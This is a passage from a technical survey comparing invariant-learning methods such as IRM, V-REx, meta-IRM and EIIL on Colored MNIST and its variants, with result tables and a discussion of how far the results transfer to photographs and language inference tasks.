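Over ten runs on Colored MNIST, F-IRM scored 63.4% in training and 59.9% at test. V-IRM scored 64.0% and 49.1%, and the 15-point difference suggests it still followed color on about a fifth of the images. IRM scored 62.8% at test in the same experiments. Its standard deviation was 9.6 points, compared with 2.7 for F-IRM, so the game formulation made the result more consistent but not more accurate.

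### IGA and Fishr: matching gradients

A network's gradient lists how the loss would change with a small change to each parameter. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, proposed inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), which penalizes differences between the gradients from different environments. As they ran it on Colored MNIST, it minimizes the average loss plus

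λ × trace(Varₑ(∇Rₑ))

where the second factor is the variance of each parameter's gradient across environments, added up over all parameters. Unlike IRMv1, IGA covers every parameter and requires only that the environments' gradients agree, not that they be zero.

In a two-bit model with one weight for shape and one for color, the squared distance between the two environments' gradients is 0.0112 if the model uses only color, 0.0056 if it uses only shape, and 0.0100 if its output is always zero. The penalty is therefore lowest for the shape-only model. It is not zero, because adding a little color would lower the loss more in the 90% environment than in the 80% one. A real network can reduce this remaining difference by weakening its connections to color in the early layers.

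In Koyama and Yamaguchi's experiments, IGA scored 62.0% and IRM 59.2% over five random seeds. Each figure is the worst accuracy over ten randomly drawn color agreement rates, not the accuracy in the standard reversed environment. Their network had four layers of 2,500 units each, which made it much larger than the one in the IRM code.

For each parameter, *Fishr* (2021) computes the variance of the gradient over the individual images in each environment, and it penalizes differences in this variance between environments. Its objective is the average loss plus λ times the average squared distance between each environment's list of variances and the mean of these lists.

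For the bias of the output layer, a constant that the network adds to every output, Fishr is V-REx with a squared loss when the prediction errors average to zero. The gradient with respect to this bias for a single image is the prediction error, which is the predicted probability of label 1 minus the label (0 or 1). When these errors average to zero, their variance is the mean squared error. A color-only classifier with 85% confidence has a mean squared error of 0.1625 in the 80% environment and 0.0925 in the 90% one, while a shape-only classifier with 75% confidence has 0.1875 in both.

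For the other parameters, Fishr also accounts for which features accompany the errors. The paper argues that matching the gradient variances also makes the curvature of the loss similar across environments, so that a small change to the parameters has a similar effect in each. To save computation, Fishr can calculate the variances for the final layer only.

### EQRM and MRI

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) has a chapter on quantile risk minimization that includes Colored MNIST tests. The method treats the environment as a random draw and minimizes a high quantile of the risk, such as the level that the risk stays below in 99% of environments. The EQRM version estimates this quantile from the training environments.

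Two environments are too few to estimate a high quantile without assuming a form for the distribution of risks. If the distribution is assumed to be normal, the quantile equals the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so minimizing it is similar to V-REx. On the two-bit task, the best pooled classifier has an average risk of 0.354 and a standard deviation of 0.068. The shape-only predictor's risk is always 0.562, so it has the lower quantile only if the multiple exceeds about 3, which corresponds to the 99.9% quantile. Minimizing a lower quantile, such as the 95% quantile, would still favor a classifier that uses color.

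MRI is known as the reciprocal of IRM because it reverses the comparison that IRM makes. IRM requires images with the same output to have the same average label in every environment, while MRI requires images with the same label to have the same average output. For images with label 1, a color-only classifier with 85% confidence has an average output of 1.04 in one training environment and 1.39 in the other, while a shape-only classifier averages 0.55 in both. MRI should therefore suppress color here, but like the domain adaptation methods that match outputs separately for each label, it depends on both environments having the same mix of digits.

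### Meta-IRM: train on one environment, test on the other

*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) returned to the nested optimization that IRMv1 avoids. Its method, meta-IRM, borrows from meta-learning, which trains a network so that a few more training steps adapt it well to a new task.

At each update, meta-IRM makes a temporary copy of the network for every training environment i and takes a gradient step on that environment's data:

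θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Rᵢ(θ)

It then measures the copy's loss in the other environment and updates the original parameters θ to lower

Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ(θᵢ′) + λσ

where σ is the standard deviation of these losses. A copy that has adapted to the 90% environment relies too heavily on color for the 80% one, and a copy that has adapted to the 80% environment relies on it too little for the 90% one. Adapting a shape-only classifier changes nothing, because its best confidence is the same in both.

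This mismatch may not increase the loss enough to exclude color by itself. If the temporary step took a color-only classifier all the way to the best confidence for one environment, its losses in the other environment would be 0.36 and 0.54, for a total of 0.91. The shape-only classifier's total is 1.12, so color would still do better on the sum of the losses alone. The standard deviation is 0.09 for color and zero for shape, so shape does better once the standard deviation is given a weight above about 2.4.

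Bae and colleagues tested how much each part contributes:

| Version of meta-IRM | Test at 90% agreement | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 0.9 |
| Without the standard deviation term | 73.0 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 3.2 |
| Ignoring how θ affects the temporary gradient | 62.6 ± 5.5 | 59.1 ± 6.3 |
| Adapting and testing on the same environment | 89.3 ± 1.6 | 13.6 ± 6.6 |

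Meta-IRM has to test each copy on the other environment, because otherwise it behaves like ERM. The standard deviation term adds six points, but the version without it still scores 64.2%. The idealized calculation is therefore incomplete, probably because meta-IRM takes short steps instead of adapting fully.

The stopping rule uses only the training environments. Training ends when the standard deviation of their validation losses falls below a preset threshold, which is close to requiring equal performance in both environments when choosing a model. The threshold, α and λ are still hyperparameters.

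Meta-IRM also performed better with less data. When Bae and colleagues halved each training environment to 12,500 images, meta-IRM scored 68.3% in the reversed environment, compared with 61.3% for V-REx and 58.5% for IRM. V-REx therefore shares IRM's problem with small datasets.

### Which scores can be compared

The table below gives accuracy in percent. A dash means the detail was not reported. The ranges in the two meta-IRM rows are accuracies on new images at the two training agreement rates.

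| Method and experiment | Training | Reversed | Selection or stopping rule | ERM start | Runs | Oracle at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, 2019 | 70.8 | 66.9 ± 2.5 | Probably test environment | 190 nearly ERM steps | 10 | 73.0 |
| V-REx, original experiment | 71.5 | 68.7 ± 0.9 | IRM's settings | As for IRM | — | 73.0 |
| MM-REx, original experiment | 72.4 | 66.1 ± 1.5 | IRM's settings | As for IRM | — | 73.0 |
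| V-REx, meta-IRM experiment | 71.1–71.5 | 68.6 ± 1.2 | — | — | 10 | 73.0 |
| Meta-IRM | 70.8–70.9 | 70.4 ± 0.9 | Similar validation losses in training environments | None | 10 | 73.0 |
| IRM, IRM Games experiment | 59.3 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | IRM's settings, better of two loss scalings | 190 steps | 10 | 71.4 |
| F-IRM | 63.4 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | Training accuracy below a threshold | Warm start of one pass | 10 | 71.4 |
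| V-IRM | 64.0 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | Training accuracy below a threshold | Warm start of one pass | 10 | 71.4 |
| IRM, IGA experiment | — | 59.2 ± 1.1, worst of ten rates | — | — | 5 | — |
| IGA | — | 62.0 ± 1.5, worst of ten rates | — | — | 5 | — |

The first five rows are reasonably comparable because they have the same oracle score and the two V-REx results agree to within 0.1 points. Bae and colleagues also list IRM at 66.9 ± 2.5, the same as the 2019 result, so they may have copied that figure instead of rerunning IRM.

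The IRM Games and IGA scores can be compared only with other scores from the same experiment. IRM's score ranges from 59.2% to 66.9% across the table, a larger difference than any later method's gain over it. Ranking IGA (62.0%) below V-REx (68.7%) would therefore be a mistake. IGA and V-REx scored 2.8 and 1.8 points higher than IRM in their respective experiments.

Meta-IRM is the only method in the first five rows whose lead over IRM (3.5 points) exceeds the spread between runs (IRM's standard deviation is 2.5). With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. V-REx's lead of 1.8 points is smaller than IRM's spread and only about twice the standard error, if its score also averages ten runs. V-REx's clearer advantage is that its runs vary less. IGA's lead over IRM exceeds the spread of either method, but it comes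 from five seeds and a different test.

Meta-IRM is 2.6 points below the oracle, and Bayesian IRM is 2.5 points below the oracle in its own experiments on 50,000 images. If meta-IRM ignores color completely, its 70.4% accuracy means it recognizes 91% of the digits correctly, compared with 96% for the oracle. Meta-IRM's accuracy is nearly equal at all three agreement rates, which supports the assumption that it ignores color and suggests that most of its remaining gap comes from recognizing digits less well.

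### Testing at several agreement rates

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation* (2023) recommends testing in varied environments, which on Colored MNIST would mean a range of color agreement rates. Bae and colleagues had already tested their models at nine rates, from 10% to 90%.

On the standard recipe, the results at these rates are closely related. Take any trained model, and let A be its accuracy on images whose color matches the label and B its accuracy on the rest. At a color agreement rate of c, its expected accuracy is

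cA + (1 − c)B

This is a straight line in c, so two rates determine the expected accuracy at all the others. Bae and colleagues' results fit the formula well. The third column below predicts accuracy at 80% agreement from the results at 90% and 10%:

| Method | 90% agreement | 80%, predicted | 80%, measured | 10% agreement | 50%, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.6 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 16.4 | 52.5 |
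| IRM | 71.4 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| MM-REx | 70.8 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| Meta-IRM | 70.9 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

The last column is also the average over any set of rates symmetric around 50%, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The methods in this table rank in the same order on this average as in the reversed environment, but meta-IRM's lead over IRM falls from 3.5 points to 1.5. The difference between the 90% and 10% columns measures dependence on color more directly. It is 72.2 points for ERM, 4.5 for IRM, 2.9 for V-REx and 0.5 for meta-IRM.

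Estimating accuracy at 50% agreement can also change the rankings. In the IRM Games experiments, IRM beat F-IRM by almost three points in the reversed environment. But IRM's accuracy was higher there than in training, which suggests that some of its runs used color backwards. From the training and test scores, the formula gives about 61.8% for F-IRM and 60.9% for IRM at 50% agreement. This puts F-IRM slightly ahead on average, although IRM's large spread makes the order uncertain.

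Koyama and Yamaguchi's test takes the worst result over ten random rates, so it also detects models that use color backwards. For a model that uses color in the usual direction, the worst result comes at the lowest rate drawn. The lowest of ten uniform draws averages 9%, close to the standard 10%, and their ERM score of 17.2% is almost the same as the 17.1% from 2019. But the lowest rate in a particular set of draws could be 2% or 20%, and that difference alone would change ERM's score by about 16 points and IRM's by about one.

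Testing a model at nine or more rates therefore adds little information about its average behavior beyond what two distant rates provide. It does reduce random error if each rate uses new images or new flips. Testing at many rates is more informative when something besides color agreement also changes, because accuracy then doesn't have to follow a straight line.

### Batch size

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation* also argues that researchers had overlooked batch size. It reports that IRM and its variants perform better with batches smaller than the full 50,000 images used in the released code. Part of a new method's apparent gain over IRM could therefore come from a batch size that suits IRM less well.

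Other results suggest that small batches can also do harm. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good IGA model with small batches, because the gradients from two such batches differ by chance even when the environments are identical. The IRM Games experiments used batches of 256 for IRM but kept the penalty weight that the 2019 search had found for full batches. If each environment supplies 256 images, sampling noise adds about 81 to the objective of a shape-only predictor, about a hundred times as much as with full environments. This may be one reason IRM's results varied so much in those experiments.

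These findings may be compatible. Noisy steps can help a network leave a poor solution, but the noise also inflates any penalty that squares a difference. The best penalty weight depends on the amount of noise, so a fair comparison would tune batch size and penalty weight together for each method. No experiment in the comparison table included this tuning for every method tested.

### Where scores stand now

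On the standard recipe, meta-IRM scored 70.4% in 2021 and Bayesian IRM scored 70.0% in 2022. A new method could gain only about three points before matching the grayscale oracle and about five before reaching the theoretical limit of 75%. If its runs varied as much as meta-IRM's, a one-point improvement over ten runs would be about 2.5 times its standard error, but a comparison based on three runs could easily miss it. Scores from modified versions of the task, such as the 2026 version with six training environments, aren't comparable with these.

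How the model is selected makes a much larger difference. Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx in DomainBed, using data from the training environments to select the model. Its average accuracy on Colored MNIST was 52.1%, about the same as for ERM and IRM. That average corresponds to about 10% accuracy in the reversed environment, 58 points below V-REx's score with the settings taken from IRM.

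## Changing the task to see when the result holds

IRM's lead over ERM on Colored MNIST depends on how the task is set up. The lead shrinks as the training environments become more alike, disappears when the labels contain no noise, and is very small with 5,000 training images or fewer. Some changes favor other methods. For example, using different digits in the two training environments favors V-REx.

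### How far apart the training environments must be

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) varied the gap between the two training environments' color agreement rates while keeping their average at 80%. Color therefore remains a better clue than shape on the pooled data, whatever the gap. A gap of ten points, for example, gives rates of 75% and 85% instead of the standard 80% and 90%.

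IRM scored higher than ERM in the reversed environment whenever there was a gap. It beat guessing once the gap reached five points, and with wide gaps it came close to the grayscale oracle's 70.6%.

The two-bit task shows why small gaps are difficult. Each environment's slope is proportional to the distance between its color agreement rate and the average rate, so the penalty on a color-based classifier grows with the square of the gap. For the best pooled classifier, the squared slope is about 0.0019 at a gap of ten points, 0.0005 at five points and 0.00002 at one point. Sampling noise alone produces a squared slope of about 0.00001 in an environment of 25,000 images, so at a gap of one point, a real difference between environments is hard to distinguish from chance.

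Adding more environments doesn't help if they fall within the same range. Choe and colleagues spread 2, 3, 5 or 10 training environments between agreement rates of 70% and 90%, and IRM scored 70.1%, 69.6%, 68.3% and 68.4%. They suggest that the score falls because the average gap between environments gets smaller. Consistent with this, ten evenly spaced rates have only 41% of the variance of two rates at the ends of the range. Each of the ten environments also has a fifth as many images as each of the two, which makes its slope noisier.

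### When shape is only roughly invariant

In the standard recipe, shape predicts the label equally well in every environment, which is unlikely in real data. Choe and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving the two training environments different label noise rates. These rates averaged 25%, the same as in the test environment, and color agreed with the label at the usual rate in each environment.

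IRM scored 66.2% when the noise rates were equal across environments and 70.4% when they differed by five points. With a ten-point difference, shape and color varied by the same amount, and IRM's score fell to about 50%. With still larger differences, it fell toward ERM's score. IRM seems to rely on whichever clue varies less between environments, even when the other clue is the one that still predicts the label at test time.

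The rise to 70.4% is odd, since the change should make the task harder. The differences in color link and label noise may partly offset each other. If the environment with the stronger color link also has the cleaner labels, a predictor can perform more evenly across the two environments by following shape and giving color a small weight opposite to its link with the label. That opposite weight also helps when the link reverses.

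### More than two classes

Choe and colleagues also divided the digits into five classes of two digits each, and then into ten classes of one. Every class had its own color, and every color had its own input channel. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Classes | Random guessing | ERM, reversed | IRM, training | IRM, reversed | Grayscale oracle, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 19.6 | 71.4 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
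| 5 | 20 | 41.0 | 82.2 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 39.2 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |

IRM beats ERM in every row, but the gap between IRM's training and test scores grows from 4 points to 25 as the number of classes increases. With more classes, IRM must be using color, memorizing training images, or both. Choe and colleagues suspect that the penalty is the cause, because it sums squared gradients over all the outputs without adjusting for their different scales.

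Memorization can raise ERM's test score with five and ten classes, as it can with two, so ERM's higher scores there don't show that adding classes makes it less prone to using color. Choe and colleagues trained the five- and ten-class networks ten times longer, and the networks reached more than 92% accuracy on the training images, well above the 85% that color alone gives.

### When shape is the better clue

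Choe and colleagues also tested two versions in which shape predicts the training labels better than color does, by 15 points on average. One keeps the 25% label noise and weakens the link between color and label, while the other keeps that link and removes the noise.

| Version | Color agreement in training | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed | Grayscale oracle, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker color, 25% noise | 55% and 65% | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
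| Usual color, no noise | 80% and 90% | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |

An ideal classifier trained on the pooled data would classify by shape in both versions and lose no accuracy when the color correlation reverses. The ERM networks scored 10 and 5 points below the oracle. They don't classify every digit confidently from its shape, so color can still decide the doubtful cases. A spurious feature can therefore reduce accuracy even when it is less predictive than shape.

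IRM completely repaired this damage in the noisy version. In the noise-free version it did slightly worse than ERM, despite training for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 500. Choe and colleagues suggest that the difference in color between the environments was too small, relative to the strong link between shape and label, for IRM to exploit. The penalty also has little effect here, because it nearly vanishes once a network gets almost every training label right.

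With little label noise, IRMv1 can select a predictor that uses color. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* demonstrates this on the two-bit task with 10% label noise and training agreement rates of 75% and 80%. Under squared loss, one predictor that combines shape and color has zero slope in both environments and a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor, so IRMv1 with a very large λ selects it. In the reversed environment its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM, 0.18 for the shape-only predictor and 0.50 for a constant output of zero. The three predictors that use the image all make the same decisions, so their losses differ because of their confidence, not their accuracy. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as color agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each. Color-using predictors of this kind exist when (1 − 2η)² > 1/2, where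 η is the noise rate, which means noise below 14.6%. For the logarithmic loss the cutoff is 7.7%. The standard noise rate of 25% is well above both cutoffs.

The same paper checked the result with real networks and squared loss, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method. The random settings were used because, the paper reports, Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen their 2019 IRM network by its lowest accuracy across the training and test environments, so their result relied on the test environment for model selection. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the standard recipe, but the two did about equally well in the version with 10% noise.

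### EIIL: guessing the environments

IRM needs to know which environment each image came from, and many datasets don't record this. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method, EIIL, that works out a useful division from the pooled data:

1. Train a reference classifier on all the images with ERM.
2. Freeze it, give each image a probability of belonging to one of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
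3. Train a new network from scratch with IRM, using the inferred environments.

The second step largely separates the images the reference classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. An image with output h and label y contributes h × (σ(h) − y) to the slope. This contribution is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong, so the contributions would cancel if the two kinds of images were mixed.

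Suppose the reference classifier follows color. It is right on the 85% of images whose color matches the label and wrong on the other 15%. Color therefore matches the label in 100% of the images in one inferred environment and 0% in the other, while shape is still right 75% of the time in both. A color-only predictor with 85% confidence has a summed squared slope of about 2.2 across these environments, compared with 0.015 across the standard ones, so the inferred environments provide much stronger evidence against color.

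On the standard recipe, EIIL scored 68.4% in the reversed environment without using the environment labels. IRM scored 65.5% with them, and ERM scored 13.8%. EIIL's lead over IRM is about as large as the spread between runs, so the more important result is that EIIL did about as well as IRM without the labels. Creager and colleagues reused hyperparameters from earlier work where they could, and they describe the resulting scores as optimistic because that work had used some validation data for tuning.

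EIIL depends on the reference classifier making the right mistakes. To test this, Creager and colleagues varied the label noise, which determines whether ERM learns color or shape:

| Label noise | Result in the reversed environment |
|---|---|
| Above 20% | EIIL matches or beats IRM |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL beats ERM but not IRM |
| Below 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

Without environment labels, ERM is the better choice when label noise is below 10%. An ideal pooled classifier would switch from color to shape as noise fell below 15%, but a real ERM network still makes some use of color below that point, which may be why EIIL keeps its advantage down to 10%.

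At low label noise, EIIL fails because it treats shape as the spurious feature. If the noise is 5% and the reference classifier reads digits perfectly, its only errors are the images with flipped labels. Shape then matches the label for every image in one inferred environment and for none in the other, while color matches 85% of the time in both. The IRM penalty therefore favors discarding shape and keeping color.

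When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference with a hand-coded classifier that used only color, EIIL did well at every noise level. This confirms the diagnosis, but building such a classifier requires knowing the spurious feature in advance. They suggest choosing a reference classifier that does much worse on validation data with the expected kind of shift, which still requires some knowledge of what will change.

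Later methods try to make the reference classifier more reliable or depend on it less. *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Mishra and Liu, 2022) runs the inference step several times, retraining the reference with ERM on the larger inferred environment after each round. If color matches the label more often there than in the full dataset, the new reference should rely on color more and divide the images more cleanly. *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (2024) infers environments from an ERM network's internal representations and reports results comparable to those of methods that use environment labels.

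*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) compares its method, EDNIL, with EIIL at 20% label noise, where a perfect shape-only classifier scores 80%. As the color agreement rate at test fell from 90% to 50% and then to 10%, EIIL's accuracy dropped from 79.6% to 71.7% and then to 63.1%, while EDNIL's dropped from 77.7% to 76.8% and then to 75.2%. At this noise level, EIIL was still using color substantially and EDNIL very little.

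### Where the color link comes from

In the standard recipe the label determines the color. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, kept that version and built three others in which color and label are linked for different reasons:

- **Selection bias:** The label is the digit's class, without noise, and each digit gets a random color. The experimenters then keep most of the images whose color matches the label and discard most of the others, or the reverse at test time. Among the images they keep, color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.
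- **Confounding:** The labels have 25% noise, and color depends on whether the label flipped instead of on the label itself. Color signals the flip correctly in 90%, 80% and 10% of images.
- **Hybrid:** Color follows the standard rule in 80% of images and the confounded rule in the rest.

They trained ERM and IRM on between 1,000 and 60,000 images, with ten runs at each size. The table gives accuracy in the reversed environment in percent, with ERM before the slash and IRM after it:

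| Training images | Selection bias | Standard recipe | Confounding | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7 / 57.2 | 22.0 / 22.9 | 34.8 / 34.4 | 34.6 / 33.0 |
| 5,000 | 76.1 / 71.2 | 24.8 / 25.1 | 32.1 / 32.4 | 37.1 / 38.9 |
| 10,000 | 84.2 / 85.2 | 25.3 / 39.6 | 33.1 / 40.7 | 37.9 / 48.5 |
| 30,000 | 90.1 / 88.8 | 30.1 / 50.4 | 32.7 / 53.0 | 39.5 / 65.0 |
| 60,000 | 91.9 / 90.4 | 28.0 / 67.2 | 32.4 / 55.1 | 40.3 / 67.2 |

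Under selection bias, IRM performs better with 1,000 and 10,000 images, and ERM performs better at the other three sizes. The digit determines the label exactly, so color adds no information once the digit is known. ERM and IRM therefore have the same ideal solution, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that they need similar amounts of data to approach it.

In the other three versions, color does add information in training, and ERM learns to use it no matter how much data it gets. IRM has almost no advantage at 1,000 or 5,000 images, but it leads by 8 to 14 points at 10,000 images and by 23 to 39 at 60,000. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that IRM can get close to the invariant solution with enough data, but the proof covers linear and polynomial models, not the neural networks in these experiments.

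The confounding version is the hardest for IRM, which scores only 55.1% with 60,000 images. Color alone doesn't predict the label in this version, but it indicates whether the label was flipped. A classifier that reads the digit and reverses its answer when the color signals a flip is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment, the same as a color-only classifier in the standard recipe. To exploit this shortcut, the network has to combine color with shape, which is harder to learn than color alone and probably explains why ERM scores about 32% instead of 10%. The shortcut may also be harder to remove, because it and the invariant feature both depend on reading the digit.

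Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight by accuracy on held-out training data, the same rule under which IRM scored 10% in DomainBed. The rule worked better here because they tried only four weights, between 10,000 and 100,000. All four are strong penalties, so their choice of range had already excluded runs in which IRM behaves almost like ERM.

### When the environments contain different images

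The standard environments differ only in how often color matches the label. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the 2020 paper that introduced V-REx, adds another difference in each of three versions:

- **Uneven classes:** Small digits are more common in one training environment than in the other.
- **Uneven digits:** The digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 are more common in one environment, and 3, 4, 8 and 9 in the other. The digits 0 and 5 are left out.
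- **Uneven shades:** Red and green each come in two shades with separate input channels, and the mix of shades differs between environments.

Three versions of the task vary how unevenly classes, digits or shades are split between the two environments, from an even split to no overlap. With the hyperparameters from the original IRM experiment, V-REx did significantly better than IRM in all three.

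Those settings might have suited IRM badly, so Krueger and colleagues also tried 340 random hyperparameter combinations at each level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, no combination brought IRM above 50% accuracy in the reversed environment. V-REx exceeded 50% with 4.4% of the combinations for uneven classes, 23.7% for uneven digits and 2.0% for uneven shades. V-REx can therefore solve problems that IRM can't, but randomly chosen hyperparameters would usually fail with either method.

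The version with two shades shows why. Suppose one shade of each color appears only in the 80% environment and the other only in the 90% environment. A network can then predict from color with 80% confidence for the first shade and 90% for the second. These confidences are correct in both environments, so its slope is zero in each and IRMv1 adds no penalty, even though the network relies entirely on color. Its losses still differ, at 0.500 and 0.325, and V-REx penalizes that difference. The same thing can happen with uneven classes and digits, because the digit indicates which environment an image probably came from.

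Ahuja and colleagues argue that IRM can help only if the environments overlap after the network has turned the images into features. Without overlap, the network never has to use one rule for both environments.

V-REx requires equal losses across environments, which is the wrong goal if one environment is inherently noisier than the other. Krueger and colleagues found that IRM succeeded and V-REx did poorly on synthetic numerical data with this difference in noise.

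### What a stronger penalty does to the spurious feature

Most of these experiments change the data and keep the penalty weight fixed. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) instead study how a network's use of a spurious feature changes as the penalty weight increases. Their mathematics comes from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetization as it heats up.

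Their simplest model has one feature, whose influence on the prediction is the product of two weights, w and θ, as in a two-layer network. When both weights are small, only the lowest-order terms of the penalty matter. If the penalty contains a suitable quadratic term, such as w², the feature's influence falls to zero once the penalty weight passes a certain value. If the penalty starts with a fourth-order term, such as w²θ², the influence shrinks steadily but never reaches zero.

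IGA and methods that match average features belong to the quadratic group, while V-REx, Fishr and IRM belong to the fourth-order group. IRM's place in the fourth-order group agrees with the two-bit calculation for IRMv1, in which the best predictor still uses color slightly at any finite penalty weight λ. IRM also has higher-order terms that, according to the theory, can make the feature's influence rise and fall as λ grows, with sharp drops at large values. That would make λ harder to tune for IRM than for V-REx.

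Wang and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in small networks, including some trained on MNIST digits. They also compared 256 with 8,192 training examples per environment. With 256, the penalties began to damage the stable features at lower penalty weights, as one would expect if chance differences between environments make a stable feature look unstable.

The theory describes where training settles, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will reach that point or collapse first. A penalty must also respond to the spurious feature, and matching average features doesn't discourage the use of color in the standard setup.

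### Which changes favor which method

| Change to the task | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wider gap between training agreement rates | IRM | The penalty on color grows with the square of the gap |
| Label noise differs by five points between training environments | IRM | Shape still varies less than color |
| Label noise differs by more than ten points | Neither | Color varies less than shape, so IRM favors it |
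| Five or ten classes | IRM, by a smaller margin | The penalty suppresses color less effectively |
| Weaker color link, 25% label noise | IRM | ERM still uses color for digits it can't read well |
| No label noise | ERM, slightly | With few errors, the penalty has little to measure |
| No environment labels, noise above 10% | EIIL over ERM | The reference classifier's errors help reveal color |
| No environment labels, noise below 10% | ERM over EIIL | The reference classifier's errors make shape look spurious |
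| Color linked to the label by selection bias | No consistent winner | Color adds nothing once the network has read the digit |
| Color linked to the label by confounding | IRM, from 10,000 images | ERM learns to combine color with shape |
| 5,000 training images or fewer, standard recipe | Almost no difference | IRM needs more data to suppress color |
| Strongly uneven classes, digits or shades | V-REx over IRM | IRM can accept a separate color rule for each environment |

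## Whether success here carries over to other data

IRM's success on Colored MNIST has mostly not carried over to other data. It does about as well as ERM on most of the photographs and drawings in DomainBed, and it gains only a few points on language tasks. Researchers offer two explanations. One is that Colored MNIST is a toy problem that suits invariance methods unusually well. The other is that using a spurious feature does little harm on most other benchmarks, so they can't show the benefit of ignoring it.

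### What the task grants

Colored MNIST gives a learning method several advantages that real data rarely offer:

- Every image comes with a record of its environment.
- Color is the only spurious feature, and every image has it. In a photograph of a cow, the pasture, the lighting and the camera angle could all be linked to the label.
- The link between color and label differs between the training environments. A real spurious link may be equally strong in all the data available.
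- Shape predicts the label equally well everywhere. In real data, two hospitals might label the same scan differently.
- The color link reverses at test, so a method can gain tens of points just by relying less on color.

### IRM on photographs and drawings

The 2020 DomainBed comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz includes five datasets of photographs and drawings. The table gives average accuracy in percent over all choices of test environment, with ERM before the slash and IRM after it:

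| Dataset | What differs between environments | Training-environment selection | Test-environment selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4 / 78.1 | 77.8 / 77.1 |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches | 85.7 / 84.4 | 87.1 / 84.6 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture, for household and office objects | 67.5 / 66.6 | 67.1 / 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 / 47.9 | 52.7 / 50.9 |
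| DomainNet | Style of picture, for many kinds of object | 41.2 / 35.7 | 41.6 / 36.0 |

Under training-environment selection, the two methods are within 1.3 points of each other on four datasets, and IRM is clearly worse on DomainNet. Model selection doesn't explain the missing advantage, because choosing hyperparameters on the test environment raised IRM's score by 55 points in the reversed environment of Colored MNIST but by at most 3 points on any of these datasets.

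A more likely reason is how the environments differ from one another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it changes what the images look like, but a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog". The difficulty is recognizing dogs in an unfamiliar style, and the IRM penalty isn't designed to help with that.

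They also trained every method on randomly altered versions of the photographs, with shifted colors and one image in ten turned gray. They describe these changes as a way to remove features by hand. ERM therefore had some protection against misleading colors, so a penalty could add less. They made no such changes to the digits, where experimenters know in advance which feature is spurious.

### From single letters to real sentences

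In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. They used data that became more realistic in stages.

Their simplest version is close to Colored MNIST. The premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the hypothesis follows from the premise if the letters match. They flip 25% of the training labels and append an extra letter that agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. At test time, the extra letter always disagrees with the label, and no labels are flipped.

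The next version uses BERT, a pretrained language model, and real sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. The experimenters put an artificial marker before each hypothesis. The marker indicates the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

The last version uses biases already present in the data. In SNLI, for example, a hypothesis that contains a negation is often a contradiction. In another dataset, MNLI, premises and hypotheses that share many words are often labeled "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a model on only the biased clue. They then sorted the examples by whether the model's prediction was right, wrong or too uncertain to count, and mixed the right and wrong groups in 70:30 and 90:10 proportions.

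The scores are accuracies in percent, except for word overlap, where they are F1 scores averaged over the two classes:

| Source of the spurious clue | Test examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | Clue always wrong | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Artificial marker | Clue right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Artificial marker | Clue right 33% of the time | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Artificial marker | Clue always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
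| Wording of the hypothesis | Clue right | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Wording of the hypothesis | Clue wrong | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap | Clue right | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Word overlap | Clue wrong | 62.7 | 64.1 |

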